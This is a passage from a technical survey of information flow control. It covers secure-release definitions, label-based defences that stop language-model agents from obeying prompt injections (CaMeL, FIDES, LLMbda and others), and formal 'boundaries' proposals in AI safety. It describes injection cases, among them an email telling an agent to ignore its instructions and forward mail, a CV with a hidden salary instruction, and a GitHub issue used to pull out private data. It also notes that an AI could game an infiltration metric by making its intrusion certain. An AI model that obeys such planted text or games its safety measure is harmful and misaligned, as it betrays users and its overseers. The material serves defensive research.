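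Their second example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer they both trust, and the labels prevent anyone from reading a bid until both agree to open it. The auctioneer endorses Alice's bid so that she cannot change it, and sends both of them a sealed copy. Bob can't read the bid, but the labels allow him to compute with it, so he adds 1 and submits the result as his own. If Alice bid 100, Bob has bid 101 without knowing either number. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and opens both, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable if someone can turn one encrypted value into the encryption of a related value.

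In both cases the program endorsed data that its supposed author could not have read. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore require transparent endorsement, which means a program may endorse data only if the people who might have written it could also have read it. The password checker must label the guess as readable by the visitor, so the stored PIN can't flow into it. In the auction, each bid should start out labeled as readable only by the person who made it. Anything Bob computes from Alice's bid is then labeled as unreadable by him, so the auctioneer may not endorse it.

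The same rule stops Wittbold and Johnson's XOR machine. To declassify its output, the program would first have to endorse the bit that the high user enters, which is both secret and untrusted.

Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. Checking any of these three conditions means comparing four runs of a program, instead of the two required for ordinary noninterference. Cecchetti and colleagues designed a small language whose type system enforces nonmalleable information flow, and implemented the rules as a Haskell library. The language does not allow data that is both secret and untrusted, such as a customer record mixed with a page from the open web, to be declassified or endorsed. This restriction is safe, but it rules out a good deal of useful work.

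### Testing the definitions

With so many definitions in circulation, Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles that a definition of secure release should satisfy, and looked for counterexamples.

- **Semantic consistency.** Rewriting a part of the program that contains no declassification, without changing what it does, must not change the verdict. Mads Dam and Pablo Giambiagi's "admissibility" breaks this principle. Suppose the policy lets a secret h out only through a function f, and f happens to return its input unchanged. A program that sends f(h) passes, and one that sends h fails.
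- **Conservativity.** For programs without declassification, the definition must agree with noninterference. A condition by Stephen Chong and Andrew Myers applies only to programs that pass a type system, so it rejects "if h > h then l := 0", although the assignment can never run.
- **Monotonicity of release.** Adding a declassification to a secure program must not make it insecure. Heiko Mantel and David Sands's version of intransitive noninterference assumes that the observer notices every declassification. It therefore rejects a program that executes l := l as a declassification if h is 42 and as an ordinary assignment otherwise. Without the declassification, the same program passes.
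- **Non-occlusion.** A declassification must not hide another leak. Delimited release fails here, since it accepts "if true then l := h × h else l := declassify(h × h)". The program leaks the square of h in the first branch, and the declassification that excuses the leak never runs.

Two of these failures are in definitions that Sabelfeld or Sands helped write. They treat a failure as a warning that needs an explanation, and don't regard the principles as compulsory. The first three principles are not enough without the fourth. Suppose a definition accepts a program if, for any two runs, either the runs look the same to a low observer or one of them executes a declassification. This definition satisfies the first three principles, yet it would accept a program that declassifies a harmless constant and then publishes every password.

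### Whether a release should happen

A harmful release can satisfy any of these definitions if the policy permits it. The program "l := declassify(pin, low)" satisfies delimited release, because the program's own declassify statements are the policy. Robust declassification accepts a trusted program that publishes every salary, as long as no attacker can influence the release.

Errors in a policy may also be hard to see. Suppose a company publishes its average salary, which is 50,000 for ten employees. An eleventh person joins, and the next published average is 51,000. Anyone can now work out the newcomer's salary:

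11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000.

Both releases follow the policy. The mistake was to assume that averages are harmless no matter how often the company publishes them, and no analysis of the payroll program would reveal that mistake.

According to Kozyri and colleagues, somebody must translate a policy stated in ordinary terms into a precise property of the system's behaviour before verification can begin. The definitions assume this translation has already been done. Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four dimensions but decided against it, because the reasons for a release depend on the application and belong to the design stage, before anyone writes code.

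The definitions still leave much less for people to check. Someone reviewing a payroll program that satisfies delimited release can concentrate on one expression and need not search the rest of the code for laundering. This works well when the designer can write down in advance what the program should release.

Escape hatches work less well when a release depends on judgement. An official who removes sensitive passages from a report before publication follows no formula that could serve as an escape hatch. A policy can require this official to review every report, but it can't specify which sentences to keep. An AI model that summarises confidential files for outsiders would raise the same problem. An attacker who can add text to those files may also influence what the model releases, which robust declassification forbids.

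## Information flow control around language-model agents

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a file, email or web page to steer the AI model that later reads it. Designers have responded by putting labels and flow policies around language-model agents. Information flow methods for ordinary programs rely on seeing which values each step uses, but a language model takes in trusted instructions, secrets and untrusted text as a single stream, and any part of it may affect any word the model writes.

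### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the usual arrangement as a loop:

1. The program sends the model the whole conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions such as `read_emails` or `send_message`.
2. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments.
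3. If the model has requested a call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and returns to the first step.

The model only produces text. The program makes the calls, so it can also refuse to make them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains a sentence telling the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the newest message to a stranger. The model may well comply. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models follow instructions from any source, and that the user's request and the emails reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

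Better training has made models less vulnerable to prompt injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had about a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. But an attacker can keep trying new wordings, and Willison points out that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. Flow control is meant to limit the damage even when the model obeys the attacker.

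### Why one message taints the rest

Under taint tracking, every message carries a label. Nobody can say precisely which words of the conversation influenced a given reply, so the program gives each reply the join of the labels of everything the model has read. Take a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

| Step | Label of the new message | Label of the conversation |
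|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The model requests `read_emails` | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The tool returns the emails | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
| The model requests `send_message` | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that a program can check before each tool call. One permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the request. The other permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

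The second policy also catches honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco, the agent could send the reply without that approval.

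The conversation's label never falls, so after reading one stranger's web page, the agent can't take a consequential action for the rest of the task, even if the page was a weather report. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) call this taint explosion in *GIF*. It is an extreme form of label creep, because a model rereads the whole conversation before every reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, lists separating the influence of different sources inside a model as an open research challenge.

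Designers have mostly avoided that challenge by keeping untrusted text out of the context in which a model chooses actions. In 2023 Willison proposed the "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model chooses the tool calls and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, turns the pattern into a system that writes and runs code. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) summarises how it works. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Acme.

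First, the privileged model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a program. It has not yet seen any email.

```
mail    := latest_email(from = "Acme")
invoice := quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", mail)
send_money(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email, and its answer goes into the variable `invoice`, whose contents the privileged model never sees. The interpreter attaches a "capability" to each value, which records where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities against that tool's policy. The policy for `send_money` might require the account number to come from a trusted source.

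If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the quarantined model may obey it, but the most harm it can do is return a false answer. The program contains no call that forwards mail, and nothing in the email can add one. But an attacker can also do damage without any instruction, by sending a convincing invoice with the wrong account number. The program then makes the calls the user intended and pays the wrong person. The policies exist to stop this kind of attack.

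The fixed program also offers less protection than it appears to. When a user asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the privileged model can write a program that makes whichever tool call the file names. Garby and colleagues saw CaMeL do this twice with its policies switched off, and the attack succeeded both times.

CaMeL has no theorem comparable to noninterference, and its developers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for future work. Its security depends on the interpreter and on the policy for each tool. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter misses leaks through untaken branches, that an attacker can exploit its retries to collect a secret bit by bit, and that inserting an untrusted value into text makes the value count as trusted. After a failed run, the privileged model receives an error message, which CaMeL censors but with no formal guarantee that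 nothing untrusted gets through.

Planning first also rules out some tasks. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the privileged model can't write the program without knowing what is on the list. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent. In AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an agent's work in four settings, they classified 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of those in the messaging app Slack as data dependent.

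### FIDES: hidden variables and typed answers

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can still decide its next step after seeing a result. It hides a piece of data only if adding it would raise the conversation's label. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The agent proceeds as follows:

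1. It calls `read_emails`. The program stores the untrusted parts in variables, and the model sees only names such as `#read_emails_0`.
2. It asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no. The answer goes into a new variable.
3. It calls `inspect` to read this answer.
4. It asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which it does not read.
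5. It calls `set_event` with that variable as the argument.

The answer in step 3 is still untrusted, but its label also records its type. Types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers through choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy may accept an action that depends on one untrusted bit, because an attacker who controls that bit can choose between yes and no but can't write instructions. Accepting it is a small endorsement, which somebody must decide to allow. If the model instead inspects the full emails, the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks later consequential calls.

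The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. The tools share a store of data, some of it secret and some public. Take a run that starts from store d₁, and let g be the combined effect of its steps on the store. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any store d₂ with the same public data as d₁, g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data. Noninterference would instead compare g(d₁) with the result of a new run from d₂, which may take different steps.

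For example, suppose the secret is a bank balance, 900 in d₁ and 50 in d₂, and low can see a public web page.

| Agent | Effect g of the run from d₁ | Page in g(d₁) | Page in g(d₂) | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the balance to the page | "Copy the balance to the page" | 900 | 50 | Violated |
| Writes "rich" if the balance is over 500 | "Write 'rich' on the page" | rich | rich | Satisfied |

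The second agent violates noninterference, because its real run from d₂ would write nothing. Explicit secrecy therefore covers only explicit flows, and it misses implicit ones such as what an observer learns from which tools the agent calls. The formal definition also counts the planner's memory as part of the program. If the model has read a secret and writes it into a message, the text is already fixed when the comparison begins, so the protection comes from the label check rather than the definition.

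Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent to call any tool with publicly visible effects after calling one that may read secrets. Phone software and web browsers use explicit secrecy instead for similar reasons. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where code and data are interchangeable, as in an agent that writes programs, because leaks through control flow can then be made efficient. The FIDES proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing.

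Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, paired with attacks from the same setting. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic loop with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

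With both agents enforcing policies, FIDES reportedly completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. With GPT-4o, FIDES completes an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings and the basic planner 42%, while an undefended planner completes 84%. Travel is the exception because the policies allow most of its tools even in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data only confused GPT-4o. With o1, FIDES reached 68% there.

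Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic loop and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues attribute to scoring errors or effects that the policies permit. This result depends on good labels. For the test, they marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but no one can know in advance which fields attackers will use in a real deployment. They also left typed answers out of the test because few tasks needed them, so the results don't show how safe or useful typed answers are.

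Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons with an undefended agent exaggerate how much flow control reduces performance. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions, so the undefended agent can reach its 84% score only if someone is there to approve every one of them.

### LLMbda: conversations with labels

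CaMeL and FIDES both fix the division between the two models in advance. In LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' 2026 language for agents, a program decides when to isolate a conversation. It can send a prompt and receive the model's reply, run an expression in a temporary copy of the conversation (`fork`), or empty the conversation (`clear`). A programmer can therefore write a quarantined model as an ordinary function that forks the conversation, clears the copy and prompts the model there. When the function returns, the program discards the copy, so the main conversation never contains the untrusted text. The answer carries the copy's label.

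Each conversation has a single label, which rises with every message sent to it. The reply inherits this label, and if the reply is code, it runs with that label as its program-counter label. Code from an untrusted conversation therefore stays untrusted when it runs.

The untaken-branch leak can also occur through a conversation. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false. It then sends a second message, saying that x is true, only if a secret is true, and finally asks the model for x. LLMbda applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule and stops the program before it sends the second message.

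The main theorem is that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, including programs that generate and run code. It assumes nothing about how well the model behaves, so even an attacker who fully controls the model's replies can't make a program without endorsements violate the policy. The interpreter verified in Lean is also the program that calls the model, which avoids the risk of a separate implementation differing from the verified one. The proof doesn't cover the network request itself, and it assumes that the model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution given the conversation.

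The theorem rules out even useful influence from untrusted data, so the language has an `endorse` expression to allow it. A program might have a quarantined model sort an email into one of eight categories, check that the answer is on the list, and endorse it for use as a subject line. An attacker can then influence at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Unlike the FIDES type labels, each endorsement appears in the code, where a reviewer can find it.

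A second theorem limits the harm endorsement can do. It shows that noninterference still holds for an observer who may see only public data, of any integrity level, however the program endorses data and whatever untrusted input the attacker supplies. Endorsement can therefore weaken integrity but can't release a secret. The basic language doesn't prevent a program from endorsing data so freely that it has no meaningful integrity guarantee. The developer must also label every data source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. In the current version, data sources and tools must be part of the program itself.

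### What the banking benchmark measured

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Like CaMeL, it writes a program before it reads any real data. If the program failed on real data, the error message would taint the conversation and any repaired program. Randori first tests and repairs the program on an artificial bank account with trusted data, then runs it once on the real account. The model may write endorsements into the program, but only before it has seen any untrusted text.

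Garby and colleagues ran each of the benchmark's 16 tasks three times without an attack, for a total of 48 runs. They also ran each task three times under each of nine attacks, for a total of 432 attacked runs per model. The results below are for GPT-5.2. CaMeL's totals are smaller because some of its attacked runs did not finish.

| Agent | Tasks solved, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
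| Randori, policies always on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |

With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without policies could be chance. Its lead over CaMeL with policies is larger and also appeared with another model, MiMo-v2.5 (31 against 18). However, Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data to get past them.

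Across the three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Much of this resistance comes from writing the program first. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the user's task would never include, so it fails even without labels. The other 47 pairs, run three times on each model, tested the policies in 423 runs, and Randori resisted the attack in 421 of them.

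Both failures came from the same pair, in two of its three runs with GPT-5.2. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a request for a different payment. The program endorsed the contents, so the label check let the payment through. Because the agent was doing what the user asked, it could have stopped the attack only by finding the text suspicious, which labels can't do, or by refusing to act on any untrusted file. Disabling endorsement stops the attack but reduces the number of tasks solved from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same attack and placed it outside what their system tries to prevent.

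Other strict systems also complete fewer tasks. SPA, Girrens and Wang's agent, writes a complete plan in a restricted language and checks all its flows before any tool runs. Turning on these checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%, mostly because legitimate tasks needed outside data to affect an action. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an agent that writes Haskell programs, which must pass type checks before they run and which use the LIO library to control flows. The agent can read data and then write more code under the same restrictions. Garby and colleagues report that its score on the Slack tasks fell from 15 of 21 to 8 of 21 when the policies were on, while CaMeL solved 7. The losses therefore seem to come more from the policies than from any one architecture.

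### Attempts to loosen the taint

One response is to estimate which parts of a conversation actually influenced a reply and to ignore the labels of the rest. Štorek and colleagues do this with GIF, short for Geometric Information Flow. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and GIF measures how much the probabilities of the next token shift when the numbers for one stretch of text change slightly. It expresses the result as the information, in bits, that the output carries about the change. To make this computable, GIF approximates the model near the current prompt by a linear channel with random noise. In the simplest case, with one number, a random change of variance τ and noise of variance 1, the score is

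½ log₂(1 + τa²),

where a is how strongly the output responds to the change. If τ = 1, the score is 0 bits when the output doesn't respond, half a bit when a = 1, and 2 bits when a is about 3.9.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits, the employer's hiring criteria 27 and the remaining text 16, so a policy can flag the recommendation as driven by the applicant. GIF found nearly all harmful flows in three benchmarks. Scores from a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which matters to customers who can't see inside the model they use.

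A Lean proof shows that, under assumptions about the model's smoothness, the score does not understate the flow for sufficiently small changes around a given prompt. This guarantee is weaker than noninterference. It does not cover attackers who replace whole sentences, and a stretch of text with a low score might have a large effect if it were worded differently. Štorek and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee because any token may weakly affect any later one, so requiring zero flow would block nearly everything.

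Costa and colleagues describe two related methods. The one by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues finds the messages that seem to have influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. The discarded messages can't affect the new reply directly, but they may still affect which messages the method keeps. RTBAS, by Peter Yong Zhong and colleagues, estimates influence from the model's internal attention scores or by asking another model to judge it. An attacker who fools either of these estimates gets a trusted label for untrusted text, so the guarantee is no longer deterministic.

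A second response is to let a model decide what may be released. FlowSeal, by Shim and colleagues, is designed to stop agents from revealing private information to other people. It attaches ownership labels to records according to where they came from. Ordinary code, which the agent's model can't bypass, checks every call that writes or shares data. If the agent has read protected records, a separate model compares them with the proposed message and judges whether the message reveals them. This model doesn't see the conversation, so the other party can't argue with it directly.

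FlowSeal reduced the share of leaked items to between 0 and 3.3% across eight attacks, and it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence. Under its theorem, protected data can reach an unauthorised recipient only through the declassifier, so the protection depends on whether the separate model recognises a disclosure, including a paraphrase or a hint. The code still guarantees that the check takes place, which a privacy instruction in the agent's prompt can't do. GIF has the same weakness when it passes flagged text to a model for the final decision. In those tests, GIF with a small judge matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 at less than one eightieth of the cost.

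Another approach keeps the labels strict and makes exceptions explicit. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that tells the model about labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. The enforcement is unchanged, but a user who endorses an email also endorses any instruction hidden in it.

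Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that once a label blocks an agent from sending something, reading more data cannot remove the block. The agent can then send it only with an approval for that exact call or after a data transformation registered in advance. To avoid the block, the agent can read risky data in a disposable branch of the conversation, similar to a fork in LLMbda. The branch returns only an answer from a fixed list, though a compromised branch can still pick a false one. The system completed 64 to 91% of tasks and let through no attacks in 1,320 protected test runs. Kravchenko and colleagues guarantee that every exception matches a recorded approval, and state that this is not general noninterference.

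### Use outside the laboratory

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation describes it as an experimental feature. When a developer turns it on in an agent's settings, the framework labels tool results, hides untrusted content in variables, and checks each tool call against policies before running it. If a call violates a policy, the framework either blocks it or asks a person whether to allow it.

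The server through which agents read GitHub's code repositories now labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The labels let a policy block an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. In the attack, a stranger posts an issue in a company's public repository asking for information from a private one, and an agent that can access both repositories copies the private information into a public comment. Under the policy, once the agent has read both the issue and the private content, its conversation is labeled untrusted and private, and it can no longer post publicly. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue without interruption.

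GitHub Copilot's command-line version has an experimental setting that enforces such policies for selected tools from GitHub's own server. For other services, Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that adds labels to existing tools. Someone still has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and choose a policy. One sample policy for sending chat messages allows any message requested in a trusted conversation. In other conversations, it allows the message if everyone in the channel may read its contents, and otherwise asks the user. This applies robust declassification, since a prompt injection can't trigger a release without the user's consent.

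GitHub's Agentic Workflows product also filters what automated agents may read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a project can restrict its agents to content from people with an explicit relationship to the project. The filter builds on decentralised information flow control, in which data and agents carry sets of secrecy and integrity tags. According to GitHub's documentation, a project can choose a label that reviewers attach to an outsider's issue or code change to raise its integrity to "approved". This human endorsement works only if the reviewer notices any instruction hidden in the text.

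## Boundaries in AI safety compared with noninterference

Every system described so far protects boundaries that somebody drew by labelling data or dividing a machine into domains. Some AI safety researchers want to protect boundaries that already exist, such as the one between a person and their surroundings. An AI violates that boundary if it poisons or brainwashes someone, but usually not if it answers their question. If somebody could state this difference precisely, an AI could follow a safety rule based on it without first learning everything people value.

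### Viscera, boundary and environment

The mathematics comes mainly from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its inside from everything else, and whose inside and boundary together make decisions that maintain this separation. Cell membranes, garden fences and national borders are examples of boundaries.

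Critch models the world as a Markov chain, which means that it moves in steps and that the chances of each next state depend only on the present one. The state at time t has four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- A, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the inside mainly controls. We can think of them as actions.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls. We can think of them as perceptions.
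- E, the environment, is everything else.

Together these parts describe the world in full detail, so no influence can travel through something the model omits.

To measure how well the boundary holds, Critch uses conditional mutual information. Let H(X | Z) be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X once we know Z. Then

Mut(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

is the number of bits that Y adds to our knowledge of X when we already know Z. Critch defines two quantities:

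```
Infil(φ) = Agg over t ≥ 0 of  Mut( (V, A) at t+1 ;  E at t  |  (V, A, P) at t )
Exfil(φ) = Agg over t ≥ 0 of  Mut( (P, E) at t+1 ;  V at t  |  (A, P, E) at t )
```

Here φ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, and Agg combines the steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration measures how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of the system's next internal state and actions, for someone who already knows its current internal state, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration measures how much knowing the system's internal state improves a prediction of what happens outside, for someone who already knows the actions, perceptions and environment. For example, reading a person's mind without waiting for them to speak would be exfiltration.

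Infiltration also limits how well we can describe the system as making decisions. A decision rule takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. It leaves out any direct influence from E, so it can be exact only if infiltration is zero. The system survives, in Critch's sense, as long as its own choices and its surroundings keep such a rule approximately true.

### From boundaries to a safety rule

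David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, made the idea part of a larger plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposed that people and AI systems build a formal model of the world, and that an algorithm then prove what a proposed AI policy would do in that model. The proof needs a specification, and davidad did not want to specify everything that is good. The "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" holds that a less ambitious specification is enough. It says that possible futures have some features, each scored at zero or below, that people can understand and that technology within reach of current science can keep near zero. Under the hypothesis, keeping them all near zero makes existential safety very likely.

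Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, collects davidad's remarks on the subject, including this chain of implications:

All principles that humanity's CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. Q is the property that davidad hopes to build from boundaries. It is much weaker than the first item and somewhat stronger than the last. Lakin's *Safety First* (2024) repeats davidad's example that you can be confident a sound won't damage your hearing if it stays below 80 decibels, even if you don't understand music.

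This modest rule leaves a lot out. Lakin quotes an explanation that the plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer arises inside the boundary. By March 2024, davidad considered the 2022 draft largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, a research programme that davidad leads for the British funding agency ARIA. But in a dialogue a month earlier, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin and davidad (2024) agreed that boundaries could express rules against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy.

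The same researcher has also explained what it means to pierce a boundary. Take two models of a person that divide the world into the same parts. In one, outside influence reaches the person only through the senses, and in the other it may arrive by any route. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model predict worse, relative to the second, than it would have done without the action. Under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), a reader tested the idea with seven cases, and davidad answered each one:

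| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Sound is part of ordinary perception |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | A separate goal must cover basic needs |
| Withholding a cure | Definitely not | An omission has no counterfactual effect |
| Enclosing their house in concrete with them inside | Probably | The model assumes people can walk to nearby streets |
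| Giving them food they would have bought | Probably not | They can refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade after they have seen an advertisement | Definitely not | The action uses a tendency it did not create |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the stimulus is unlike any that people normally meet |

The last row matters most for persuasive AI, and davidad called it a weak point of the concept. As one remedy, davidad suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

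Another reader doubted that any definition could succeed. They argued that someone can torture or destroy a person without piercing a narrow boundary, but that if the boundary covers the person's entire state, everyone pierces everyone's boundary all the time. The second row partly supports the first half of this objection. Lakin and davidad both accept that boundaries formalise only part of safety, and davidad would add a few positive goals, such as supplying clean water. The second half also applies to noninterference, which rejects most useful systems when it covers everything an observer can detect.

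Duettmann (2023), in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, connects these proposals to computer security through object capabilities. In this style of programming, one object cannot read or alter another's contents. It can only send a request, and the recipient's code determines the response. The sender also gives the recipient only the access the task requires. Duettmann treats this as a working precedent for boundaries between people and advanced AI. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, similarly attributes a "computational membrane" to a computer system that verifies what it receives and signs what it sends.

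Object capabilities are a form of access control, though, so Tom, Dick and Harry's problem with the copied file remains.

### Comparing the terms

Critch's formulas amount to a flow policy that penalises four direct flows (E to V, E to A, V to P and V to E) and allows the rest. Information from the environment may reach the inside only through P, and information from the inside may reach the environment only through A. The policy is intransitive, like the one for Rushby's encryption device.

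| Boundary theory | Information flow control |
|---|---|
| Viscera and environment | Two domains that may not interfere with each other directly |
| Passive boundary | Authorised channel inwards |
| Active boundary | Authorised channel outwards |
| Zero infiltration | Integrity of the inside |
| Zero exfiltration | Confidentiality of the inside |
| A decision rule that fits perfectly | A single-step condition of the kind used in unwinding proofs |
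| No counterpart | Labels |
| No counterpart | A chosen view for each observer |
| Not yet formalised | Declassification and endorsement |

The comparison with unwinding is fairly close. If states that agree on V, A and P always give the same probabilities for the next V and A, then by induction the environment can affect the inside over a whole run only through the sequence of perceptions. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin counts only infiltration as a boundary violation and treats exfiltration as a loss of privacy. This distinction resembles the one between integrity and confidentiality.

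The lack of labels limits what the theory can forbid. A flow policy can label a doctor's letter as trusted and a stranger's as untrusted. In Critch's model both people belong to E, and anything either of them puts on the passive boundary counts as perception. One commenter objected that cells usually let viruses in, and asked what distinguishes a virus from a nutrient if the answer may not refer to the cell's preferences. Another remarked that knowing an attacker can reach you only through the expected entrance helps little. Rushby's device had the same limitation, because his policy allowed a Bypass that forwarded entire messages.

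Critch's theory also has no observer. Its variables cover the complete state of the world, so leaks through clocks or caches, which a noninterference proof can miss, count as exfiltration. But so do body heat and the faint electrical fields around a brain, whether or not anyone could learn something from them. Exfiltration would also be hard to compute in practice, because doing so requires knowing the complete state of the world.

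Deliberate release is the largest gap. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's own decision rule settle whether to open, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. The formulas do not capture this distinction, because they measure only how much crosses. The dialogue between Lakin and davidad contains a more urgent case. A patient may consent to surgery, but without some rule about consent, an overzealous AI guardian might stop the operation. davidad would like "boundary protocols" for such cases, and credits the idea to Critch, but did not see how to fill in the mathematics. Duettmann also lists the problem as open, and suggests modelling protocols on verbal consent and administrator logins.

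Declassification research would be a natural place to start in modeling consent. A patient's consent to surgery covers what may be done, who may do it, where in the body and when. Sabelfeld and Sands found the same four dimensions in policies for releasing secrets. Robust declassification would also require that whoever benefits from the consent be unable to manipulate it.

### A route that nobody uses

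The two theories disagree even about a very small system. Suppose a person has an implanted insulin pump with a forgotten radio receiver. Let E be 1 if a stranger transmits a certain code and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if the pump then releases a dose. The mechanism is V := E. Everything else stays constant, so conditioning on it makes no difference. If the stranger transmits with probability p, then

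Mut(V; E) = H(V) − H(V | E) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

because nobody who knows E has any uncertainty left about V.

| How often the stranger transmits | Infiltration | Pierced, in davidad's sense | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | No | Violated |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 bits | When the stranger transmits | Violated |
| Half the time | 1 bit | When the stranger transmits | Violated |
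| Always | 0 bits | Yes | Violated |

Noninterference compares V under E = 0 and E = 1, whatever the probability of each, and V differs. Infiltration depends on φ, so a pump that nobody has ever attacked gets the same score as one without a receiver. The problem is worse in the last row, where the intrusion always happens and so adds no information. An AI instructed to keep infiltration low could comply by making its intrusion certain. The definition in the third column avoids this because it compares the action with its absence, provided that the model of the person describes the pump as it behaves without the signal.

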